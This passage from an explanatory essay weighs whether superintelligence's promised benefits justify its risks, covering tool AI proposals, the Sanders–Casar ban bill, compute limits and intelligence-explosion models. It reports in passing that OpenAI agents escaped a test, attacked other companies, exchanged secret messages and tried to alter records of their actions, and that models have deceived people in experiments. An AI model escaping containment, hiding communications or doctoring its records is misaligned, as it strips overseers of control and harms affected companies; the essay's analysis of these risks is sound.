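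His first reason is that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. He fears that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. His second reason is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked other companies. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

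That incident is a problem for the advice to develop AI quickly and then pause before launch. In Bostrom's models, the AI is dangerous only at launch, so developers can study it safely during the pause, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. If more capable systems can escape in the same way, building one is risky even before launch, and a company that rushes to do so may never get the chance to study it.

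Amodei agrees that time is worth more once capable systems exist to examine. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because learning about today's risks from the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he believes even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. By the earlier arithmetic, a two-year delay would be worthwhile for people now alive if it cut the risk of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points, even if the promise were certain to come true.

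His plan has three steps. AI companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. In September Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would let evaluators check whether a company has slowed down without giving them the power to make it do so.

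By November Amodei was proposing legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. This is a good objection to treating the break-even risk as permission to proceed. Even if the promise justified a 20 per cent risk, a developer wouldn't be justified in taking it when a few more months of work could reduce it to 10 per cent.

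OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. In October 2025 it aimed to build an AI that could do research entirely on its own by March 2028. The Decoder reports that Altman and chief researcher Jakub Pachocki now expect AI to do a significant fraction of the research alongside people by then, and want an international body that could slow development if necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the company admitted in September that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

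At the end of November, Altman and Brockman went further by proposing limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and mentions treatments for disease among the benefits. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman warn that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one with the goals its makers intended, if it were far beyond human understanding.

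They also write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future. Taken literally, that rules out the kind of trade that Bostrom calculates, because no number of extra years would compensate for losing control. It also means giving up part of the promise, at least for a while. An AI slightly better than the best oncologists might be enough to cure most cancers. But if the cure needs a much more capable AI than the limits allow, OpenAI would hold off on building it, and patients would have to wait longer for the cure.

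## Whether the benefits can be had without superintelligence

The fourth premise of the argument from the promise is that no safer or cheaper route offers as much as superintelligence. The main alternative is *tool AI*, built to do bounded tasks under human direction without combining high autonomy, generality and superhuman ability. Chess programs and systems that look for tumours in mammograms are both tool AI. If such tools could deliver most of the promised cures and clean energy, people could in practice pursue those benefits without pursuing superintelligence.

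Tools weaken the case for superintelligence even if they deliver less. Bostrom's break-even risk compares the years people could expect with superintelligence to the years they could expect without it, and good tools would increase the second number. Suppose tools would raise the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 60, and superintelligence would raise it to 65 if it didn't kill everyone. With *x* as the chance that it does, building it raises life expectancy only if

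$$(1-x)\times 65 > 60, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x < 1-\frac{60}{65}\approx 8\%$$

Without the tools, the break-even risk for the same superintelligence would have been 38 per cent. But if superintelligence would bring the full 1,400 years, the tools lower the break-even risk only from 97 per cent to 96. So how much the tools lower that risk depends heavily on whether superintelligence could do something enormous that they can't, such as ending ageing.

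### What AlphaFold solved

The best-known scientific tool of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Working out one shape in a laboratory could take years, and for half a century biologists tried without much success to predict shapes from the amino acid sequence alone. In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold in a contest to predict structures that laboratories had found but not yet published, and most of its predictions were nearly as accurate as experimental results. Two years later DeepMind and its partners released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

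AlphaFold cannot choose a disease to work on, order chemicals or hold a conversation. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) estimates that training it took a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades, and nobody has a comparable collection of solved examples for the causes of Alzheimer's.

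Researchers still have to do a lot of laboratory work even with AlphaFold. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) checked its predictions against experimental data and found that even the most confident ones had errors about twice as large as those in good experimental structures. About a tenth of those predictions were too inaccurate for detailed work such as drug design. Researchers also can't tell from a structure alone whether blocking the protein would help a patient. In 2023, researchers at Insilico Medicine used an AlphaFold prediction to find a molecule that binds to a protein linked to liver cancer. They needed only 30 days and seven compounds, which is very fast, but the result was still just a molecule that worked in a test tube. If a tool like this saved a year of design, a ten-year drug programme would still take nine years.

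AlphaFold came from a company founded to build AGI, and that goal helped fund it, but such tools can also come from groups without that goal. Within months of AlphaFold's win at the 2020 protein-structure prediction contest, David Baker's university laboratory had built a system nearly as accurate, using some of DeepMind's ideas. Baker won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins, and two DeepMind researchers shared the other half for AlphaFold.

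### What the proposals would leave unbuilt

The engineer Eric Drexler made an early proposal for having very advanced AI without a superintelligent agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objects that studies of superintelligence usually assume a single mind pursuing its own goals, and he proposes a collection of AI services instead. In his slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler argues that AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks that AI can learn to do. AI would then help to improve AI until there was a service for practically every task, including creating new services.

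The only thing Drexler would leave out is the single agent in charge. Together, the services could do anything a superintelligence could, but they might not count as one under Bostrom's definition, for the same reason that the scientific community doesn't. Drexler called the framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and the description has held up only in part. In 2019 most AI systems did one job each. A few years later companies were selling a single language model to write code, translate letters and give medical advice.

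Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, would have people build less. He thinks the worst dangers come from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and he would allow systems that lack at least one of these. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A knowledgeable system that only answers questions is general and capable but passive. A personal assistant can be general and autonomous if it isn't too intelligent. Full AGI and superintelligence have all three properties, so he would have nobody build them until people know how to do so safely and have collectively decided to. He also proposes a legal limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations on the computing that goes into any model, more than anyone had used when he wrote.

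In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that has no agency. One part generates theories to explain data, and another answers questions by weighing those theories and gives a probability for each answer. If the system considered two theories of Alzheimer's equally likely, it could calculate which experiments would give different results under each theory, and people could then run one of them. To stop the system from influencing events through its predictions, they would have it predict what would happen in a world where it didn't exist or had no effect.

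Scientist AI could in principle understand more than any human, so it gives up less intelligence than Aguirre's cap on computing might. Bengio and colleagues list three uses for it: speeding up science, checking the actions of riskier AI agents, and helping people build superintelligence more safely later. The third use makes the proposal partly a way to postpone superintelligence. Because the paper presents a research plan, not a working system, its claim that scientists could get most of what they want from a machine that never acts is still untested.

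Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants to keep the word superintelligence but apply it to systems that mostly specialise in one field and have limited autonomy. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he predicts that these systems will bring "almost all the benefits" of AI without the most extreme risks. He would not build an unlimited, highly autonomous system that keeps improving itself, because nobody he has met can explain how to contain one. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes Suleyman's "medical superintelligence", just as it excludes the chess computer Deep Blue.

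Suleyman's main evidence is a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed 85 per cent of a set of very hard published cases, while doctors diagnosed about 20 per cent. The doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines, which anyone would want a doctor to use on such cases. The system also got its best score by coordinating several copies of a general model from OpenAI, so the specialised tool relied on a general one. Suleyman's first example of humanist superintelligence is a companion that helps people to learn, act and get things done, which sounds neither specialised nor passive.

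Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability. Nothing obliges the company to do so, and Suleyman admits that less safe systems may develop faster. Aguirre's plan would address this by binding everyone by law.

### A letter with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The statement begins its explanation by saying that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". Its signatories can therefore believe much of what Altman says about medicine and still want to prohibit him from building superintelligence.

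The signatories are a varied group. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, counted more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates. This many people could agree partly because the letter is short. It doesn't say who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how the public would show its support.

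The institute also released a poll of Americans. According to a comment on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), a forum post about the letter, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition, and it is easy to tell a pollster that a dangerous technology should be proven safe first. The 64 per cent figure would be more informative if the same people had also said how many years they would wait for a cancer cure. Still, 5 per cent is very low support for roughly what the companies were doing at the time.

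### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the idea into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Unlike the letter, it would ban superintelligence permanently. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. Developers would also have to stop work on any AI trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

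People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, compares this to existing prison terms for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the summary calls "the corporate death penalty".

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". The pause would not cover AlphaFold, because the threshold is roughly 50,000 times the computation AlphaFold needed, but it would cover GPT-4 if Epoch AI's estimate of that model's training computation is right. The bill would therefore pause work on nearly every leading general model, including successors to models that doctors and programmers already use.

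The bill has some support inside the industry. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". But the article also says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill did not yet have a number when Sanders and Casar unveiled it on 23 September, and no vote had been reported by early December. Unpassed bills expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

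### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" makes the classic objection to all these proposals. Branwen first argues that a trading program that waits for a human to approve every trade will lose to one that doesn't, so customers will pay more for the agent. Branwen also argues that a system that can choose which data to look at, which experiment to try and how to use its computing time will learn more than one that takes whatever people give it. Agents should therefore become more intelligent than tools as well as more convenient.

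The industry has since moved in the direction Branwen expected. Aguirre notes that companies had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". A year later, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents escaped onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Sanders's office was promoting a bill, so it had reason to pick the most alarming details. But a system that could only answer questions could not have done any of this.

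Aguirre replies to the argument about money by proposing to change who pays for accidents. Companies whose systems combine all three dangerous properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so a victim wouldn't have to prove negligence, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. Companies whose systems lacked one of the properties would be treated more leniently. This liability would make an agent that earns a little more than a tool a worse investment, because the agent could also bankrupt the firm.

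The commercial advantage of agents also varies a lot between industries. Waiting for human approval ruins a trading program but makes little difference to drug development. If people spent a full working day reviewing each of 50 major decisions in the seven years of experiments and trials, that would add about 3 per cent to the time. The promised benefits are mostly in medicine and energy, where projects take years anyway, so people could stay in charge there with little delay.

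Branwen's argument about learning is harder to answer. Bengio and colleagues think that a system can work out which experiment would be most informative without having goals of its own, and the Alzheimer's example shows how. It is an open question whether such a system would discover as much as an agent that can try many small things by itself. Aguirre also concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that can't easily be turned into an agent. He suggests training such systems to be bad at planning ahead or to avoid questions about what to do, though someone who stole one could presumably try to reverse that training.

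### Whether the general models were needed

The mathematics results of 2026 seem to count against specialised tools. Google DeepMind's specialised systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, but in November 2026 a general model, Claude, helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. If general models have an advantage in mathematics, the most abstract subject, they may have a larger one in biology, which is much messier.

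Supporters of tool AI can accept this, because a general model needn't be autonomous. For example, Alpöge guided Claude's search, and Lean checked the result. As a compromise, Aguirre would also let developers use about half of a limited computing budget for general training and half to make the model superhuman in a narrow range of tasks. The general training would supply the common sense that a purely narrow system lacks.

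The results also support separation in practice because Claude is not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Mathematicians got a proof that some of them had expected to wait decades for, without anyone building an intellect superior in practically every field. But they might not have got it under the proposed rules. If Congress had paused all training above 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2023, the models of 2026 would probably not exist. A rule strict enough to prevent superintelligence with a comfortable margin will also prevent some useful models that fall well short of it.

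### Drawing the line and policing it

The bill's history shows how hard it is to define superintelligence in law. The sponsors' early summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which arguably describes models already on sale. The version they unveiled three weeks later covers only systems that exceed human performance in most tasks, according to Stan. It still doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform. Today's leading models may beat the average adult at most written tasks, but not the best expert in every field. Developers would want to know which comparison a court would use, since they could face 20 years in prison. The other definition, the ability to disempower humanity, is clearer, but nobody can test it directly.

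Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with warning signs of superintelligence, such as the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. These signs are easier to test for. But researchers have caught several existing models deceiving people in experiments, so the bill, read strictly, would ban those models too.

Legislators usually deal with vague dangers by limiting something they can measure. Drunk-driving laws, for example, set a limit for alcohol in the blood. Limits on computing apply the same approach to AI, but developers learn to get the same performance from less computing. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, after five years a developer could do with 10<sup>27</sup> operations what would take nearly 10<sup>29</sup> today. Aguirre accepts that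 the cap would have to fall over time and might eventually stop being useful.

The limit looks easier to police than to define, at least for now. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips. Aguirre proposes building the rules into the chips. A chip could be made to connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of any cluster, or to stop working after a certain amount of computation until its owner got a new licence. An inspector could check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Light covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply arrives within that time, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away.

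All this requires governments to want it, and a ban in one country might only move the work to another. The bill would require the new department to seek international agreements, and Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a pause at home until there is an international agreement. The day before he and Sanders unveiled the bill, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Trump was using the word to mean AI in general, and that ambiguity is another difficulty for anyone trying to ban superintelligence.

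### Whether some problems need the general system

Amodei's hopes for biology depend on AI being more than a tool. In "Machines of Loving Grace" he asks readers to imagine a virtual biologist that does everything human biologists do, including designing experiments and directing people or robots to run them. He thinks a better tool for analysing data would not bring most of the benefit. Aguirre answers him almost directly, writing that we "don't need a server farm full of a million digital geniuses" because there are already millions of clever humans who could do far more with better tools.

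In the earlier example of a ten-year drug programme, researchers spent three of the years thinking. Tools that let them think twice as fast would save a year and a half, and a superintelligence that thought instantly would save all three years. A patient waiting for one particular drug would therefore get it only a year and a half sooner with superintelligence than with the tools. Tools might also provide part of any further saving, because predicting whether a molecule is toxic is the kind of bounded task that suits them.

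The bigger difference is in how many research programmes can run at once. Tools need people to use them, and training a biologist takes many years, whereas a company can copy a virtual one in minutes. So Amodei is probably right that tools wouldn't fit a century of progress into a decade. Aguirre doesn't really dispute this, and he admits that curing every disease would take longer without AGI, which he calls "a real cost".

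Aguirre thinks waiting is justified despite its drawbacks, because people could still build superintelligence later but might not get a second chance if they rushed. He adds that "almost everyone" would still get the benefits after a wait, but that depends on how long it is. At 62 million deaths a year, more than nine in ten people now alive would survive a delay of ten years, but most of today's adults would not live through a delay of fifty. The argument is strong for a delay of a few years but, at least for people alive today, much weaker for the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill.

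### Making people wiser first

Another option is to use the delay to better prepare the people who will have to make the decision. Aguirre would allow much more powerful systems only after humanity has developed the scientific understanding and institutions to handle them, and he hopes AI tools will help develop both.

Some ways of raising human capacity are old and cheap. Children with severe iodine deficiency score around ten points lower on intelligence tests than other children, and iodised salt prevents this for a few cents per person a year. The more ambitious ways are slow. Shai Carmi and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the embryo with the best genetic score out of ten would raise a child's IQ by only about 2.5 points on average with the methods of the time. Better genetic data would increase the gain, but a child conceived in 2027 would still not finish a doctorate until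 the 2050s. Anyone who wants more intelligent humans to make the decisions about superintelligence would first have to delay it for about thirty years.

More intelligence might not help with this decision, because the people now racing to build superintelligence have enough of it and mainly lack a way to agree with their rivals. Tools might help with that. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment with more than 5,000 people in Britain, who discussed divisive political questions in small groups. A language model read everyone's opinions, drafted a statement that the group might accept, and revised it after their criticism. The participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

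That is a modest result, and agreeing on a paragraph is much easier than agreeing to close a coal mine. But disagreement is a large part of why poverty and climate change persist, and this tool helped people agree even though it was far from superintelligent. It also left the decision to them. A superintelligence that persuaded everyone to accept a climate treaty might get a better treaty, but they would have more reason to doubt that the decision was their own.

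### Which benefits tools could bring

AI tools seem likely to bring many of the promised benefits that depend on doing known things better. They can help doctors diagnose patients and help chemists design drugs and vaccines for diseases that people already understand fairly well, including many infections. They can forecast the wind and identify poor households for cash payments. The IEA's and Stern's estimates of AI's climate savings didn't assume superintelligence either, though some of the evidence behind them is thin. Suleyman expects cheap and abundant renewable energy before 2040 and thinks specialised AI will play a big part in it. Much of that energy would come from solar panels that people can already buy.

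AI tools probably can't provide benefits that depend on replacing people altogether, such as Amodei's compressed century or economic growth far beyond what human workers with very good software could manage. They also might not protect a country from a rival that built a superintelligence, which is why Aguirre's plan depends on China's agreement. Tools can't share the benefits with people who can't pay either, but a superintelligence could do so only with its owners' permission or by acting without it.

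Nobody knows whether several of the largest promised benefits require superintelligence. Fusion and cheap carbon removal may need only better materials, and AI tools are well suited to searching for those. A series of ordinary discoveries might be enough to cure Alzheimer's, or it might take an idea that no human researcher would ever have. Ageing is the most important case, because it accounts for the difference between 65 years and 1,400 in the calculation of how much risk superintelligence could justify. It involves many processes at once and has no well-organised archive of solved examples, so it seems less suited to AI tools than protein folding was. Even a superintelligence would face a delay, because the only sure way to confirm that a treatment lets people live to 150 is to wait until someone reaches that age.

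## Whether the promise gives good reason for long-term concern

Someone who doubts that superintelligence will ever cure Alzheimer's may still think governments should prepare for it. Long-term concern here means devoting money, research and political effort now to what superintelligence might do, good or bad, over the coming decades or centuries. Its defenders make three main arguments, only some of which depend on the promise.

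### The power to help and the power to harm

The *shared-power argument* is for people who believe the promise:

1. Superintelligence would be able to do what its makers promise.
2. Anything able to do that would also be able to do enormous harm.
3. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that neither the system nor the people in charge of it would do such harm.
4. A real chance of enormous harm deserves concern before the harm arrives.

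If all four premises are true, anyone who expects superintelligence to solve humanity's problems should also be afraid of it.

Much of the knowledge that helps people can also hurt them. A machine that could design a vaccine for any virus would have to understand what makes viruses infectious, and somebody could use that knowledge to make a virus worse. Bostrom expected in 2003 that mature nanotechnology would both end ageing and disarm nuclear powers. In September 2026 Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 19 co-authors, some of them from OpenAI and Anthropic, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They argue that if AI took over AI research, medical cures could arrive years or decades early, and so could new biological attacks, cyberattacks and AI systems that nobody can control.

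The premise about harm is weaker for modest promises. An AI that only made solar panels cheaper would be hard to turn into a weapon, and AlphaFold can't harm anyone by itself. People who make broader promises therefore have more to explain. Andreessen, who calls AI a universal problem solver, wrote in 2023 that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity was "a profound category error", because AI is only mathematics and code that people build and control. Even if he is right that AI will never decide anything, a universal problem solver could work out how to shut down a hospital's computers for anyone who asked.

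Long-term concern doesn't require believing the whole promise. Someone who thinks the promise is hype may still have reason to worry, even though the argument above applies only to believers. A superintelligence able to cure diseases might never get a drug through trials, yet its ability to break into computers would be just as dangerous. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) goes further, arguing that AI could pose an existential risk without matching humans' general abilities. For example, a fairly unintelligent system could do so if people gave it control of enough nuclear missiles.

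### Why harm may need less than benefit does

Chan and colleagues argue that AI may speed up some threats more than the protections against them. Their example is an AI that could design both a vaccine and a dangerous virus. Before the vaccine does any good, a regulator has to approve it, a factory has to make it, drivers have to keep it cold, and a nurse has to inject each person who agrees. But one person could release the virus, which would then make its own copies.

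Benefits usually need many people to cooperate, whereas a single person can sometimes do great harm. If *n* groups have access to a dangerous capability, and each has an independent chance *p* of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 100 groups each have a 1 per cent chance of carrying out an attack, the chance of at least one attack is 63 per cent, and it rises with each additional group. A promise with four parts, each 80 per cent likely, has only a 41 per cent chance of coming true because every part must succeed, so a cure becomes less likely with each step it requires.

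But attackers face bottlenecks too. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several trained scientists, yet when it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo in 1993, it killed no one because it had used a harmless strain meant for vaccines. An AI could have pointed out the mistake, but the cult would still have had to get a deadly strain, grow it and turn it into a spray that people would inhale. If slow experiments and factories would hold back cures, they should also hold back armies of robots.

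Work done on computers has fewer such bottlenecks. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies in July 2026, and then tried to alter the records of their actions, needed neither approval nor a factory. But defenders of computer systems can also work at AI speed, so Chan and colleagues think that defence could keep pace with attack. The asymmetry therefore seems strongest for harms that copy themselves in the physical world, such as viruses, and weakest for harms that somebody has to build one at a time. Where it holds, the world could suffer some of the harms of superintelligence even if the promise fails.

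### Preparing for a serious attempt

The *serious-attempt argument* doesn't require anyone to believe the promise:

1. Capable, well-funded organisations are trying to build superintelligence.
2. They have a real chance of succeeding within a few decades.
3. Success would have enormous effects that would be hard to reverse.
4. Useful preparations take years, so people have to begin before they know whether the attempt will succeed.

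It would follow that governments should prepare now, much as a town near a volcano has an evacuation plan.

Nobody disputes that the attempt to build superintelligence is serious. Chan and colleagues write that the leading AI companies are investing more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. But this investment shows only how much investors want superintelligence, or the profits they expect along the way, and not whether it can be built. The Apollo engineers knew where the moon was, while the AI companies have no comparably definite target. A serious attempt can also fail, as Isaac Newton's attempt at alchemy did.

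The more preparation costs, the more likely superintelligence must be to justify it. Preparation that costs *C* and would avert a loss of *L* if superintelligence arrives is worth doing when the chance of arrival is greater than *C*/*L*. For example, a reporting scheme that cost $100 million and would avert $100 billion of damage would be worth having if that chance were greater than one in a thousand. A permanent ban needs a much stronger case because it would also give up any cures superintelligence might have brought.

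Many of the preparations Chan and colleagues recommend are fairly cheap. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how they divide computing power between experiments and AI researchers, and any incidents involving AI systems they use internally. Governments would write emergency plans and run war games. Most of this would be useful even if AI never became superintelligent. The stronger proposals, such as limits on how fast AI may improve, are riskier, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse such powers to slow every company except one it favours.

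### Whether AGI is imminent

Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, a group of philosophers and computer scientists, reject the premise that the attempt has a real chance of succeeding soon. Their article *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (4 November 2026) is largely a reply to Chan and colleagues. Hattiangadi and colleagues call the expectation of imminent AGI "baseless" and conclude that any rational estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe should be "minuscule".

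Chan and colleagues expect progress to come from a feedback loop in which AI gets better at AI research, acts as a larger and faster workforce, and so produces better AI. OpenAI can generate roughly ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one test, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a researcher a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output could match the work of 20 million researchers, while leading companies now employ thousands. Allowing for error, Chan and colleagues put the range at 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

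More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because good ideas get harder to find. Let *A* be the quality of AI software. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, once AI does all the research, the growth rate of *A* is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where *c* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra researchers add, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *λ* is larger than *β*, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If it is smaller, progress slows down.

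The best available estimates put the ratio *λ*/*β* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, which would mean acceleration. But they are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the range that has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value extends well below one. The estimates also come from years in which computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have been due to more chips.

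The projected tenfold speed-up within a year and a half comes from the averages of these estimates. Each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. The first would take 4.5 months, the third about 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. But training a leading model can take three months or more, so to keep to this pace, improvements would soon have to arrive faster than developers can train new models. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could keep improving the same model instead, but they admit that nobody knows how much improvement this would allow.

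Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds that growth can head towards infinity only if the time needed to go round the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Even without that, growth can still be faster than exponential, which would be fast enough to cause problems.

Hattiangadi and colleagues object that bottlenecks could appear anywhere, including in cognitive science, where progress may first require a conceptual breakthrough. They also point out that nobody has a precise plan for building AGI. They question why we should expect machines to know how to build machines more intelligent than themselves if people don't know how to do this.

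The point about bottlenecks is fair, but Chan and colleagues discuss several of them and claim less than their critics suggest. They wrote that "tentative extrapolations" point to AI completing research projects of several months by mid-2028, and that people should take full automation within a few years seriously. Hattiangadi and colleagues wrongly attribute to them a prediction that AI research will be fully automated by 2028.

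The argument about not knowing how would also rule out things that have already happened. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, though its programmers could not have beaten him themselves, and evolution, which involves no knowledge, produced human intelligence. Hattiangadi and colleagues also describe the arrival of AGI as "highly uncertain" and, a few paragraphs later, call the chance of catastrophe "vanishingly slim". The second claim does not follow from the first, because being very unsure whether something will happen is not a reason to think it almost certainly won't.

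Confident claims about what AI can't do have also come to look wrong. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) stated that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. That figure comes from Anthropic itself and helps to promote the company. But OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that its researchers could do in hours or days.

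Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of Chan's co-authors, wrote in *Import AI 455* (2026) that he did not expect AI to build its own successor without human help in 2026. He thought somebody might demonstrate this with a smaller model within a year or two, and that it would be harder with the most advanced models.

### Growth that stops

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects to a stronger claim than imminent AGI, namely that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In one model by Bostrom, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that such extraordinary growth requires extraordinary evidence, which defenders of the claim haven't provided.

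He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and the ones that remain are deeper and more cunning. Between 1971 and 2014 the semiconductor industry doubled the capacity of its chips about every two years, but its research became 18 times less productive, so it needed huge increases in staff and money to keep up that pace. In medicine, a billion dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and to less than one in the 2000s. That trend is also a reason for caution about promises of many new cures.

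Rapid growth often stops, too. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population growth and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion. An AI researcher could make a similar mistake by extending METR's curves far enough.

Thorstad is right that a few years of fast growth don't show that it will continue through many orders of magnitude. But Bostrom's superintelligence only has to be much smarter than the best humans, not a thousand times smarter than the average one, so progress could slow down a lot and still get there. Chip progress continued for decades because the research workforce grew as ideas got harder to find. The feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe would also provide a growing workforce, and an AI company could copy its researchers instead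 of hiring and training them as the semiconductor industry had to.

All this makes superintelligence within a few years uncertain, but not so unlikely that governments can ignore it. That is enough for the serious-attempt argument to justify at least cheap preparations. Hattiangadi and colleagues also give a reason for concern that applies even if nobody ever builds AGI. They think the race to build it could help push the climate past a point of no return, because companies will meet most of the extra energy demand with fossil fuels. They may exaggerate, since data centres cause only a small share of the world's emissions, but that share will still do some harm.

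### The size of the future

The *long-term value argument* adds the interests of people who don't exist yet:

1. A future person's welfare matters as much as that of a person alive now.
2. If humanity survives, the future could contain vastly more people than the present.
3. An existential catastrophe would destroy most of that future.
4. People can do something now that makes such a catastrophe slightly less likely.
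5. The best option is the one with the highest expected value.

On these premises, a tiny reduction in the risk from superintelligence could do more good than curing a disease.

Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" made an early version of this argument. He estimated that every second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses at least a hundred trillion potential lives. Even so, reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because the galaxies will last for billions of years and a short delay loses only a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom concluded that if humanity could otherwise expect a billion good years, utilitarians should accept a delay of up to ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. His 2026 paper could justify a high break-even risk only because it left out these future people.

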